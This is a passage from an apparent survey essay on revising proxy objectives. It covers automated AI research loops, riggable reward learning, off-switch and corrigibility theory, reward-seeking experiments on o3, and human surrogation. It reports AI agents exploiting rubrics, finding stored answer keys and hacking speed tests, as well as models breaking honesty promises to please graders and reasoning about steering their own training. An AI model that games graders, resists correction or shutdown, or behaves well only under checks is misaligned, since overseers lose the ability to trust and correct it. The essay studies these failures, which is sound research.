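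The anchor also limits how far the judges can improve. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor lets the judges drift, and that a good one confines them to distinctions it already contains. They suggest using the anchor as a guardrail and adding other objectives, as they did with the AI-written papers.

### An anchor of ten examples

An anchor can apparently be very small. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, build a metric out of small programs that each detect one kind of fault. An evolutionary search combines these detectors so that the metric agrees with ten reference examples. The search also uses the consensus among detectors on unlabelled outputs. A second set of examples, not used in the search, serves as an audit. A system called Double Ratchet evolves this metric together with the skills of the agent it scores.

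Zhang and colleagues had no existing metric to beat, so they tested how much of the benefit of an accurate metric their system, Double Ratchet, could recover. They ran the same skill-building process with correct answers, or with the best available rubric, and measured the improvement on held-out tasks. Double Ratchet achieved 88% to 110% of that improvement across programming, database queries and report writing. The 110% presumably reflects noise or a flawed rubric, since a metric learned from ten examples is unlikely to work better than an accurate one.

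When they removed the safeguards that tied the metric to its reference examples, the metric collapsed into a "vacuous detector". It did not collapse when they removed the process for adding and retiring detectors. Anchoring the metric was therefore essential, much as it was in *EvoRubrics*.

The metric also failed in the report-writing task, where the agent's new skills exploited the rubric. An independent judge caught this, and Zhang and colleagues repaired the metric with a single detector. Another judge, with knowledge of the task, then preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference. The evidence that prompted the repair came from outside the loop, although both judges were automated.

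*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) also revises an agent and its grader in turn. Across four benchmarks, it consistently outperformed systems that improved the agent under a fixed grader, and the grader improved too.

### Where revision faced a comparison

The main systems differ most in what can contradict the current proxy, and in what the researchers compared revision with.

| System | What is fixed | What changes | Who revises | Outside check | Tested against no revision? |
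|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Evolve-Training | Training stack and supervising agent's rules | Search policy | Supervising agent | Public leaderboard, consulted every round | No |
| SAGA | Written goal | Objectives, weights and scoring programs | Planner, with or without scientists | Scientists' comments in two modes; laboratory tests after the search | Yes, but only on computed scores |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Anchor examples and replacement rule | AI judges | Automated search | Anchor during the search; held-out tasks afterwards | Yes, mostly with one run of each |
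| Double Ratchet | Reference examples | Fault detectors and how they combine | Automated search | Unseen anchor and independent judge | No; compared with an accurate metric |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of revision as clearly as InterEvolve's did for robot rewards, in large part because of the computing required. InterEvolve could repeat its trials because a simulated kick takes little computing, whereas each of Shi and colleagues' experiments is a long training run on a cluster of processors. Running a second campaign without revision would roughly double the computing needed.

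### Leaving the metric alone

Some automated research goes well without any revision of the metric. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents train faults such as deception and sycophancy out of small language models. For each fault, the agents tried to improve performance on three to five fixed benchmarks. Their score was the geometric mean of the progress on each benchmark, measured as a fraction of the distance to a perfect result. A method that closed 90% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. A method also failed, whatever its score, if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

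Each fault also had one benchmark that was hidden from the agents. On all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on this hidden test. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. Using a broad proxy seems to have prevented some failures that would otherwise have required revising the proxy. But people had chosen and validated these benchmarks beforehand, for faults that researchers already knew how to measure, and beating an untrained model is a modest standard.

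Hiding scoring data from agents can matter as much as choosing a good metric. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes eleven ways the evaluation failed during months of automated work on tasks such as reviewing contracts. In one case, agents found stored answer keys and got a perfect pass rate when their true rate was 68%. The objective may have been sound, and rewriting it would not have removed the answer keys. The paper recommends treating an AI judge's verdict as advice and using fixed, rule-based checks to decide which changes to keep.

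*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, AIDE², that keeps both the metric and its data out of its agents' reach. One agent rewrites the code of another, which then works on a fixed set of AI engineering tasks with a fixed budget. The second agent sees public scores while it works, but the system grades it on data it never sees and keeps a rewrite only if the grade beats the previous best.

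Over eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while an agent that people had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the human-developed one on four outside benchmarks, which are a fairer test because the system had selected for the grade.

Srikanth and colleagues also looked for reward hacking on a kind of task that had not been used in the selection. The agents had to write faster code for graphics processors, and their proxy was a speed test on the isolated code. The researchers then put the code into real training programs to see how much of the speed-up remained. By this measure, the original agent hacked the reward in 55% of 38 cases, the final agent in 32%, and the human-developed agent in 39%. Selecting by a fixed grade on private data had apparently favoured more honest methods, though the researchers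 don't know which rewrites were responsible. One possible cause is a new instruction reminding the agent that its score would depend on private data. Another rewrite was meant to guard against lucky results, but when the researchers replayed it, they found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose.

One of the changes affected the evaluation. If a single test case failed, a private scoring script crashed on all of them, and the final agent's code included a patch to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. The repair looks legitimate, but it presumably also raised the agent's own grade, and an agent able to make it could probably alter a working scoring script too.

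## Can the optimiser steer the revision?

Engineers revise a proxy using evidence from what the optimiser did. Readers rate articles the feed showed them, and raters compare responses the policy wrote. An optimiser that can predict how this evidence will change its proxy may therefore gain by producing different evidence. Suppose the feed's software can predict that repeated complaints about shallow articles will lead the engineers to adopt a stricter score. It could avoid the complaints by finding better articles or by driving away the readers who complain, and the second may be easier.

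If the software's results will be scored on the next proxy, it gains by steering the engineers towards one that is easy to score well on. If only the present proxy counts, it gains by preventing any revision.

### Learning an objective while pursuing it

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses an agent that learns its reward function while pursuing it. In the paper's running example, a child asks one parent whether to value a career as a banker or a doctor, and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to do well in, so a child who ends up valuing it gets a reward of 10, while one who ends up valuing medicine gets 1.

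Whether the child learns anything by asking depends on what the child already believes about the parents:

| The child's beliefs | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
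| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |

With the beliefs in the top row, the child picks a career by picking which parent to ask. If the parents agree, the answer is already fixed, and asking either parent reveals it. In the middle case, the choice of parent still determines the child's career if the mother would in fact say banker and the father doctor, even though the case looks safe because neither parent offers a better prospect.

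To define these types, Armstrong and colleagues let the agent act and observe until it has a complete history $h_n$. A learning process $\rho$ then gives each candidate reward function $R$ a probability $P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$. Let $\mu$ be the environment, which determines what the agent observes after each action, and let $\xi$ be the agent's prior beliefs about which environment it is in. The process is *uninfluenceable* if there is a rule $\eta$ that gives each reward function a probability based on the environment alone, such that

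$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi).$$

In other words, facts outside the agent's control fix the objective, and the agent's history only provides evidence about those facts.

No such rule exists for the middle row of the table. If the child asks the mother and she says "banker", the process becomes certain of banker without knowing the father's answer. Banker must therefore be correct even in the world where the father would say "doctor". If the child asks the father instead and he says "doctor", the same argument makes doctor correct in that same world.

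The weaker condition, *unriggable*, concerns only averages. Let $e_\rho(h_n)=\sum_R P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R$ be the average reward function after a complete history. The process is unriggable if, from any partial history $h_m$, the quantity

$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\;e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. The agent then can't shift the objective in any direction on average. In the middle row, asking either parent gives an average of half the banker reward and half the doctor reward. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

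### Why unriggable is not enough

Armstrong and colleagues give a chess example in which the agent reverses its objective even though the average stays the same. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards without swapping the sides. Whatever it chooses, it has a 50% chance of earning its reward for a white win and a 50% chance of earning it for a black win, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning, so it swaps.

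A partial converse also holds. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable process with the same average rewards over a large enough set of environments. The agent cannot influence the objective in the new process, but that objective can still be wrong. For the child in the middle row, when both parents would say banker, the new process treats 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward as the correct objective. The agent's best policy is the same under both processes, so the chess player still loses on purpose.

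A riggable process can lead an agent to do worse under every reward function it might end up with. Suppose that asking the mother loses 1 point under both reward functions, and the child again knows that she will say banker and the father doctor. Asking her yields 9 and asking him yields 1, so the child asks her. Yet asking the father would have yielded 10 instead of 9 under the banker reward, and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor reward. The child gives up a point under both reward functions in order to choose which one applies. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this when it follows its best policy, while every riggable process produces this behaviour under some relabelling of its rewards. A feed that drove away its critics might likewise lose both clicks and satisfied readers, and still score higher because the engineers kept a lenient measure.

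### What would have been in the envelope

As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the objective by what would have happened without the agent's interference. Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function somebody wrote and put in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't affect what was written. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the note itself. If it refers to what the envelope *would* have contained in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, the agent can still write a note, but that note is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

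Formally, the designers choose a default policy $\bar\pi$ and let the original learning process run on the histories which that policy would have produced:

$$P(R\mid\eta_{\bar\pi},\mu)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\bar\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h_n,\rho).$$

The right side contains the default policy but not the agent's own, so the result is uninfluenceable whatever process the designers started from.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid world. Money lay one step north of the agent's starting square and a stethoscope one step south. The father stood one step west and the mother two steps east. Reaching the money earned 10 under the banker reward, reaching the stethoscope earned 1 under the doctor reward, and every step subtracted 0.1. An agent that asked neither parent still gave equal weight to each reward. The counterfactual agent's default policy was to walk to the mother, so the correct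 reward was the one she would name. The researchers trained each agent 1,000 times.

| What the agents know about the parents | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
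| They agree, answer unknown | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, because only hearing it would change the reward. In the second, it avoided both parents because either would have committed it to the doctor reward. It took the money instead and credited itself with half of the banker reward. In the third, it asked the father because he was nearer, and when the parents disagreed it pursued the wrong career. The counterfactual agent's advantage is partly a matter of definition, since the experiment counts the mother's answer as correct. The standard agent's refusal to ask in the second case doesn't depend on that definition, because both parents would have given the same answer.

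For the feed, the engineers could approximate this by leaving some readers on the old ranking and basing revisions only on their answers. The new ranking could not then drive those readers away or change their standards. But they would never see the misleading headlines that the new ranking had found, and retraining worked for reward models because it used fresh judgements of new outputs. The engineers could show those readers samples of articles from the new ranking, but then the optimiser would again have some influence over the evidence.

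Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Any loop in which people revise the proxy is such a process. Their alternative requires the designers to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. They leave open whether a process could be nearly unriggable and still easy to modify.

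How much this matters depends on how far ahead the optimiser looks. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the current reward model scored each response without counting the response's effect on the next reward model, so training gave no direct reward for steering. Agents that work through several revisions are closer to the child's position. A-Evolve-Training's frozen rules prevent its supervising agent from demoting the leaderboard, but the agent still chooses which experiments supply the evidence.

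### Would an agent accept a revision?

A robot pursuing its current objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the objective afterwards. It has a similar reason to resist a revision, because it would then stop pursuing the old proxy. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot would let a human decide whether to switch it off.

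In their game the robot has an action in mind whose value to the human is $U$, which may be negative. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a value of zero, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's aim is to maximise value for the human, but it doesn't know $U$. With $\pi_H(U)$ as the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$, the incentive to wait is

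$$\Delta=\mathbb E[\pi_H(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb E[U],\,0\}.$$

A perfectly rational human allows an action exactly when its value $U$ is positive, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

People make mistakes, and these change the result. Suppose the feed's software is considering a new ranking that will either raise reader satisfaction by 10 points or lower it by 10:

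| Software's confidence that the ranking is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

At 99% confidence, the software does better by bypassing the fallible judge. With these symmetric stakes, waiting for the judge is better exactly when the software is more likely than the judge to be wrong.

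Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general version for a robot whose beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\pi_H'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi_H'$ measures how sharply the human's approval rises with the value of the action, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of consulting someone who can tell good actions from bad, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if those overrulings were random. In the paper's example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, and the second term should outweigh the first because the car knows what to do and the toddler doesn't.

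A robot that takes its proxy literally has no uncertainty, so it defers only to a human who never errs. Inverse reward design would supply some uncertainty by treating the proxy as evidence about what the human wants. Readers shouldn't rely much on the particular formula, though. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the formula's assumptions about beliefs and human error typically unrealistic, and shows that under arbitrary assumptions the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

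In both analyses, the human judges the action by its value. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers the case where the human and the robot have different information. Even a perfectly rational human may switch the robot off because they lack a fact that only the robot has, which gives the robot a reason to bypass them.

### Paying the agent not to care

An older approach tries to remove the incentive to resist without relying on uncertainty. Armstrong proposed it in 2010 as "utility indifference", and Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky examined it in *Corrigibility* (2015). A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off.

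The idea is to compensate the agent for whatever it loses when somebody presses the button. Let $p(a)$ be the probability of a press after the agent takes action $a$. Let $V_N(a)$ be the value the agent expects if nobody presses the button, and $V_S(a)$ the value it expects if somebody does. If the designers add a bonus of $V_N(a)-V_S(a)$ after every press, the agent's total becomes

$$(1-p(a))\,V_N(a)+p(a)\,\big[V_S(a)+V_N(a)-V_S(a)\big]=V_N(a).$$

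The probability of a press has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by blocking the button or getting somebody to press it.

The main defect follows from the same equation. The agent now plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it has no reason to keep the button working. If the wire corrodes, the agent won't spend any resources to repair it. If the quickest plan happens to involve cutting the wire, the agent will cut it. It also has no reason to give a similar button to any new software it writes. In the feed example, the program would never tamper with the survey but would let the survey form break during an update.

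Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the result in *Corrigibility* as showing that a robot is at best indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. They trace the problem to treating the human's decision as a chance event. If the human presses the button with a fixed probability, regardless of what the action is worth, then waiting leads to either acting or stopping at fixed odds, and its expected value can't exceed that of the better option. The robot can prefer to keep the switch only if the human's decision gives it information about the action's worth.

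### When the agent has learned enough

Relying on uncertainty has a defect, which Eliezer Yudkowsky called the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that defers because it is unsure of the purpose has less reason to defer after each survey answer it reads. In the table above, learning moves the software from the top row to the bottom one, where it stops waiting for a judge who makes mistakes. In the formula, the benefit of consulting anyone shrinks to zero as $\sigma$ does.

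The agent may not have to wait until it is sure. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the only source of information about $U$, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources could disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide. The feed's software could learn about readers by watching them, without giving anybody the power to overrule it.

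An agent can be confident that it has learned the purpose and still be wrong, which weakens the reply that an agent which really has learned it no longer needs correcting. If none of the purposes it considers is the true one, more evidence will still concentrate its belief on one of them. It will then regard further objections as human error, exactly when a revision is most necessary. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) concerns this kind of failure, in which mistakes in the agent's model of human preferences remove its incentive to obey.

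Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer a better reply in a footnote. Even a robot that understood the human's preferences perfectly might not know which action satisfies them. The human could know some fact about the world that the robot lacks, which would give it a reason to wait. New situations also bring new uncertainty, as the lava did. This reply is weakest for an agent that is better informed than its supervisors.

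Designers could also strengthen the agent's incentive to wait by keeping it less certain than the evidence warrants. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that this lowers the value the robot produces, and that the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. For example, an agent that ignores half of what it has learned about readers will rank articles worse.

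Yudkowsky's objection seems right if uncertainty is meant to be a permanent safeguard. It is weaker over a few rounds of revision, while the agent still has a lot to learn and people can judge the results well. After that, the ability to revise the objective has to depend on something the agent's beliefs can't change, such as an evaluator and permissions that the agent can't alter.

### What current models do when the grader disagrees

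The models above assume that an agent pursues an objective and reasons about what will happen to it. Language models trained by reinforcement learning needn't do either. One trait that would make them more like such agents is *reward-seeking*, which Meinke (2026) distinguishes from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. The boat that circles for points is reward hacking, but it has no concept of a reward. A model that could cheat on a coding test but refrains because it expects the grader to notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

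Such a model is hard to recognise, because a model that aims to help the user will usually write the same code. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents describing a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that both copies write code in the style their documents say the grader prefers.

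Describing only the grader's taste had not worked, because models trained to please another authority inferred that this authority shared the grader's preference, so they changed their style too. Giving the two authorities conflicting preferences removed this ambiguity. The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership, and it identified the right authority each time on short programming tasks.

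Højmark and colleagues then applied it to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They used three style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the models' preference between them changed comparatively little during training. So the models weren't simply becoming more responsive to documents in general.

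Another test involved more than style. The model had promised to be honest, and keeping the promise meant failing to complete a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by nearly 70 in the late one. Before reading any documents, the late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. Both sets of documents made the early version more honest, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading about honesty at length has this effect whatever the grader rewards. The gap between columns is therefore more informative than any single percentage.

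In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. Learning to exploit one flawed proxy may therefore make a model more responsive to graders in general.

These versions of o3 are not the model OpenAI released, and the tests cover coding tasks chosen partly because the researchers expected the trait to be strongest there. The trend also varied between evaluations. The experiments measure whether a model follows a grader when the grader and its developers disagree, not whether it would try to change what the grader rewards or resist a change somebody else made. A reward-seeking model might readily accept a revised proxy, since it would start pursuing the new one.

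The greater danger is that the model will treat the outside check as one more grader. It will then behave well during the check whatever it does elsewhere, and the engineers will see no reason to revise the proxy. Højmark and colleagues point out that training on more situations doesn't necessarily help, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards gets full marks in those too. It can also be hard to tell how the model interprets the check. OpenAI reports that by the end of capabilities-focused training, some of its models reasoned about evaluation so elaborately that researchers couldn't easily tell whether a model thought it was in an alignment test. Some models also recognised such a test correctly but misjudged which behaviour it rewarded.

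The trend may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it does count against assuming that any reinforcement learning with automatic graders will produce reward-seeking.

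### Why training might favour reward-seeking

Researchers have begun to work out which traits this kind of training should spread. The developers of Beam, a language model, borrow an idea from population genetics in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If a behaviour appears in a fraction $p$ of attempts and scores $\bar A$ above the average on the same tasks, then each batch of training strengthens it by

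$$\Delta\theta = c\,p\,\bar A,$$

where $c$ is a constant of the training method. A behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts therefore gains ground a tenth as fast as an equally rewarded one that appears in 10%. The developers found that prevalence and advantage together predicted how behaviours changed during training better than prevalence alone.

By this logic, a habit of steering revisions would spread only if the current proxy rewarded it, whereas a habit of working out what the grader will reward could help in every round and on many tasks. *Physics of RL* explores this in a toy model where each attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, and practice in one environment carries over to others. If reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as task-specific skills do, adding environments eventually makes it dominate, even when it starts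 out very rare. The toy model is heavily simplified; for instance, it assumes that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help on attempts that involve reasoning about reward. A commenter on the post objected that reward-seeking may depend on the local skill in each environment, in which case training might gain more by improving that skill directly.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This complicates the case for broad proxies, such as the sets of benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used, because variety might also favour a general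 habit of pleasing graders. The framework describes how traits spread under given conditions, but it doesn't establish that any particular model has this habit, or that a model with it would interfere with a revision.

### Reasoning about future versions

The closest thing to evidence of steering comes from models that reason about their own training. In October 2026, Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, without prompting, how its actions during training would shape later models. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* adds that models sometimes describe their successors as future versions of themselves.

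The child in Armstrong and colleagues' example needs this kind of foresight to choose which parent to ask. But a model may mention a consequence without acting on it. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* similarly distinguishes being able to explain what an action would lead to from letting that knowledge constrain the choice. Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour rather than written reasoning because the reasoning often doesn't match the final action. A model may also be aware of something without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

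To show that a model had steered its revision, researchers would have to compare successors trained with and without the actions that such reasoning led to, and find that they differed in the way the model intended. The occasional reasoning in GLM-5.3 is much weaker evidence. Apollo Research thought the model was trying to protect goals it believed its developers wanted, but warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. If the developers had found a mistake in those goals and changed the reward to correct it, a model that reasoned this way might have worked against the correction while believing it was serving the developers.

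## What keeps the purpose itself from changing?

A model that protects what it takes to be its developers' goals treats those goals as fixed. But people's goals also change, often without an optimiser influencing them. If the purpose drifts towards the proxy, the outside check finds no mismatch between them, and nobody sees a reason to revise the proxy.

Suppose a hospital's managers want healthier patients. They track the readmission rate, the share of discharged patients who come back as inpatients within 30 days, because people who leave too early tend to return. Over two years the rate falls from 18% to 14%. Then a doctor notices that staff now put many returning patients in observation beds, which don't count as admissions. Patients who die at home after discharge aren't counted either.

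### Three acts that look alike

The managers could start counting observation stays and deaths, which would correct the proxy. They could define "healthier" as "able to manage daily life at home a year later", which would make a vague purpose more specific. Or they could decide that the hospital's real job is to keep people out of hospital beds, which would replace the purpose. In each case they would probably say that they had learned from experience and improved their goals.

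To tell these apart, the managers can go back to old cases and compare verdicts.

| Patient | Readmission score | "Healthier patients" | "Able to manage at home after a year" | "Fewer people in hospital beds" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers at home | Success | Success | Success | Success |
| Goes home too early and dies on day 10 | Success | Failure | Failure | Success |
| Returns on day 5 with an infection, then recovers fully | Failure | Success | Success | Failure |
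| Lives for years but can't leave bed | Success | Unclear | Failure | Success |

Correcting the proxy changes the score but not which outcomes fulfill the purpose. Once the score counts deaths, the second patient's outcome scores as a failure, which everyone already agreed it was.

Making the purpose more specific settles unclear cases, such as the fourth patient, without changing the clear ones. The philosopher Henry Richardson requires that whatever satisfies a specified norm also satisfy the original. That condition is necessary but not sufficient here. "Healthier patients under 65" meets it, because a healthier 60-year-old is a healthier patient, but the hospital would have dropped everyone older from its purpose. The managers therefore have to check both that no clear failure now counts as a success and that every clear success still does.

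A replacement changes at least one clear verdict. Under "fewer people in hospital beds", the patient who died on day 10 becomes a success.

The test works only if somebody recorded the verdicts before anyone proposed the change, because people often misremember their past judgments as matching their current ones. It also depends on which cases are in the file. Suppose the hospital has a ward for dying patients, and its staff are proud of how well they control pain. None of these patients will be managing at home in a year, so the more specific statement would count the ward's best work as a failure. The managers would have accidentally replaced part of the purpose, and they would not have noticed from the four patients in the table.

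### Where to keep a purpose

The obvious way to keep a purpose fixed is to write it down. The wording then stays the same until somebody edits it, but different readers can interpret it differently. A surgeon may take "healthier" to mean alive, while a physiotherapist takes it to mean walking. AI graders have similar trouble. When OpenAI built tests of whether its models follow the Model Spec, it found that grading became more accurate when each test came with a short note on what would count as compliance, although the document should in theory have been enough for a grader to work from.

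A panel of doctors, nurses and former patients can judge cases that nobody foresaw when writing the statement. But members leave, and those who stay may get used to whatever the hospital produces. The hospital can check for this by mixing files the panel has already graded in with new ones. Suppose the panel regrades 100 old files and changes 20 verdicts. If its members are merely inconsistent, changes in the two directions should be about equally common. If 17 of the 20 go from failure to success, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 400 tries. The panel has either become more lenient or learned something, and should have to explain which.

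The hospital could also check which patients are alive and living at home after five years. Nobody can change a death rate by persuasion. But the figures arrive late, perhaps after the hospital has changed its treatments twice, and they improve if it simply admits fitter patients. Somebody also had to choose which outcome to record, and if they misread the purpose at the start, they won't find out from the figures.

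These places go wrong in different ways, so it makes sense to use more than one. For example, if a panel grows happier while five-year survival falls, the panel's rising satisfaction needs an explanation.

### Taking the measure for the goal

Accounting researchers have studied how the people who run such systems lose sight of the purpose. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) gave the name *surrogation* to managers' tendency to act as though a performance measure were the strategy it represents. In two experiments, they found more surrogation when pay depended on a single measure of the strategy than when it depended on several.

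The financial incentive to chase a score doesn't fully explain this behaviour, which persisted when the incentive was gone and even when maximising the measure meant giving up money. A later paper, *Surrogation*, found that the mere presence of a measure was enough, with no pay attached. Its explanation is that surrogating takes less mental effort.

In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) had 80 online workers play managers. Those on performance pay were more prone to surrogation, or treating a measure as if it were the strategy itself, than those on a fixed wage. Whether the imaginary company had a controlling or a flexible culture made no difference, but participants only read about the culture in a short scenario, which is a poor substitute for working in it.

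*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found that managers who helped choose the strategy surrogated less. Deliberating about the strategy without choosing it didn't help, which surprised the researchers. If the same is true in the hospital, consulting ward managers about the purpose will do little to protect it unless they also help choose it. Keeping a purpose fixed for a long time may also be risky, because eventually nobody working there will have chosen it.

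*Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), by Mandy Cheng, Linda Chang and Kelly Wang, is more encouraging. It tested flexible measurement systems in a product-innovation setting and found that the flexibility reduced surrogation. Perhaps a manager who has seen the readmission score change twice is less likely to confuse it with health. These findings all come from experiments in which people make a few managerial decisions. They are good evidence that the confusion arises easily, but we can't infer much from them about how far it goes over ten years in a real hospital.

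C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) concerns a change in the purpose itself. It opens with a couple who wore fitness trackers on a European holiday with an old friend. They wouldn't go to the opera because it offered too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that step counts mattered more than the opera or the dinners.

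In value capture, as Nguyen defines it, a person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers simplified, usually numerical versions of them, and the simplified versions come to dominate the person's reasoning. Citation rates can do this to academics and grade averages to students. Numbers have an advantage because they are easier to think with in private and easier to defend in public. The drawback, according to Nguyen, is that people stop adjusting their values in light of their own experience and take them "off the rack" instead.

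A manager who surrogates has mistaken the measure for the purpose, and a reminder may correct the mistake. A captured manager sincerely cares about the readmission rate, so they will honestly say yes when asked whether the hospital is still serving its purpose, and their answer won't reveal that their values have changed. Comparing today's verdicts with those in old files works better because it doesn't rely on anyone noticing a change in their own values.

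However, capture can be hard to tell from a change of heart. The couple on holiday might have decided they would rather be fit than see operas. According to Nguyen, a change of heart would leave them willing to lower the step target if it were making them miserable, whereas capture would not.

### Criteria that change during grading

Outside checks often depend on people's judgement, which can change within an hour. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who use language models at work as they built automatic graders for a model's outputs. The model's task was to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets. Participants marked outputs as good or bad, and a program called EvalGen used the marks to select tests for each of their criteria.

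Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading helped them work out what those criteria were. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For instance, two participants first failed any output with an extracted entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often the model produced such entities, they wanted to require only that *most* entities be proper nouns. One of them also admitted giving bad grades to outputs that didn't seem bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

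Adding a criterion for something nobody had considered makes the purpose more specific. Relaxing "all" to "most" is harder to classify, because outputs that had clearly failed now pass. The participants corrected a proxy if they wanted a useful list of names and the rule stood in for that, but they lowered their standards to suit the model if they wanted only proper nouns. Nobody had written down which they wanted. Shankar and colleagues describe the participants as reinterpreting criteria "to better fit the LLM's behavior", which suggests that they changed at least some criteria to accommodate the model.

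Participants also interpreted the same written criterion differently. All of them had a rule against hashtags in the output. One thought it meant the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another thought the model should return "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same test, which checked for the hashtag character and matched only what the second person wanted.

The sessions lasted about an hour and most participants used a task the researchers supplied, so it isn't surprising that they started with vague ideas of what they wanted. Doctors reviewing their own patients might hold firmer views. Still, Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely settle the criteria before judging some outputs. If that is right, a hospital can't protect its purpose by writing perfect instructions for the panel and then forbidding changes.

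### The case against a fixed purpose

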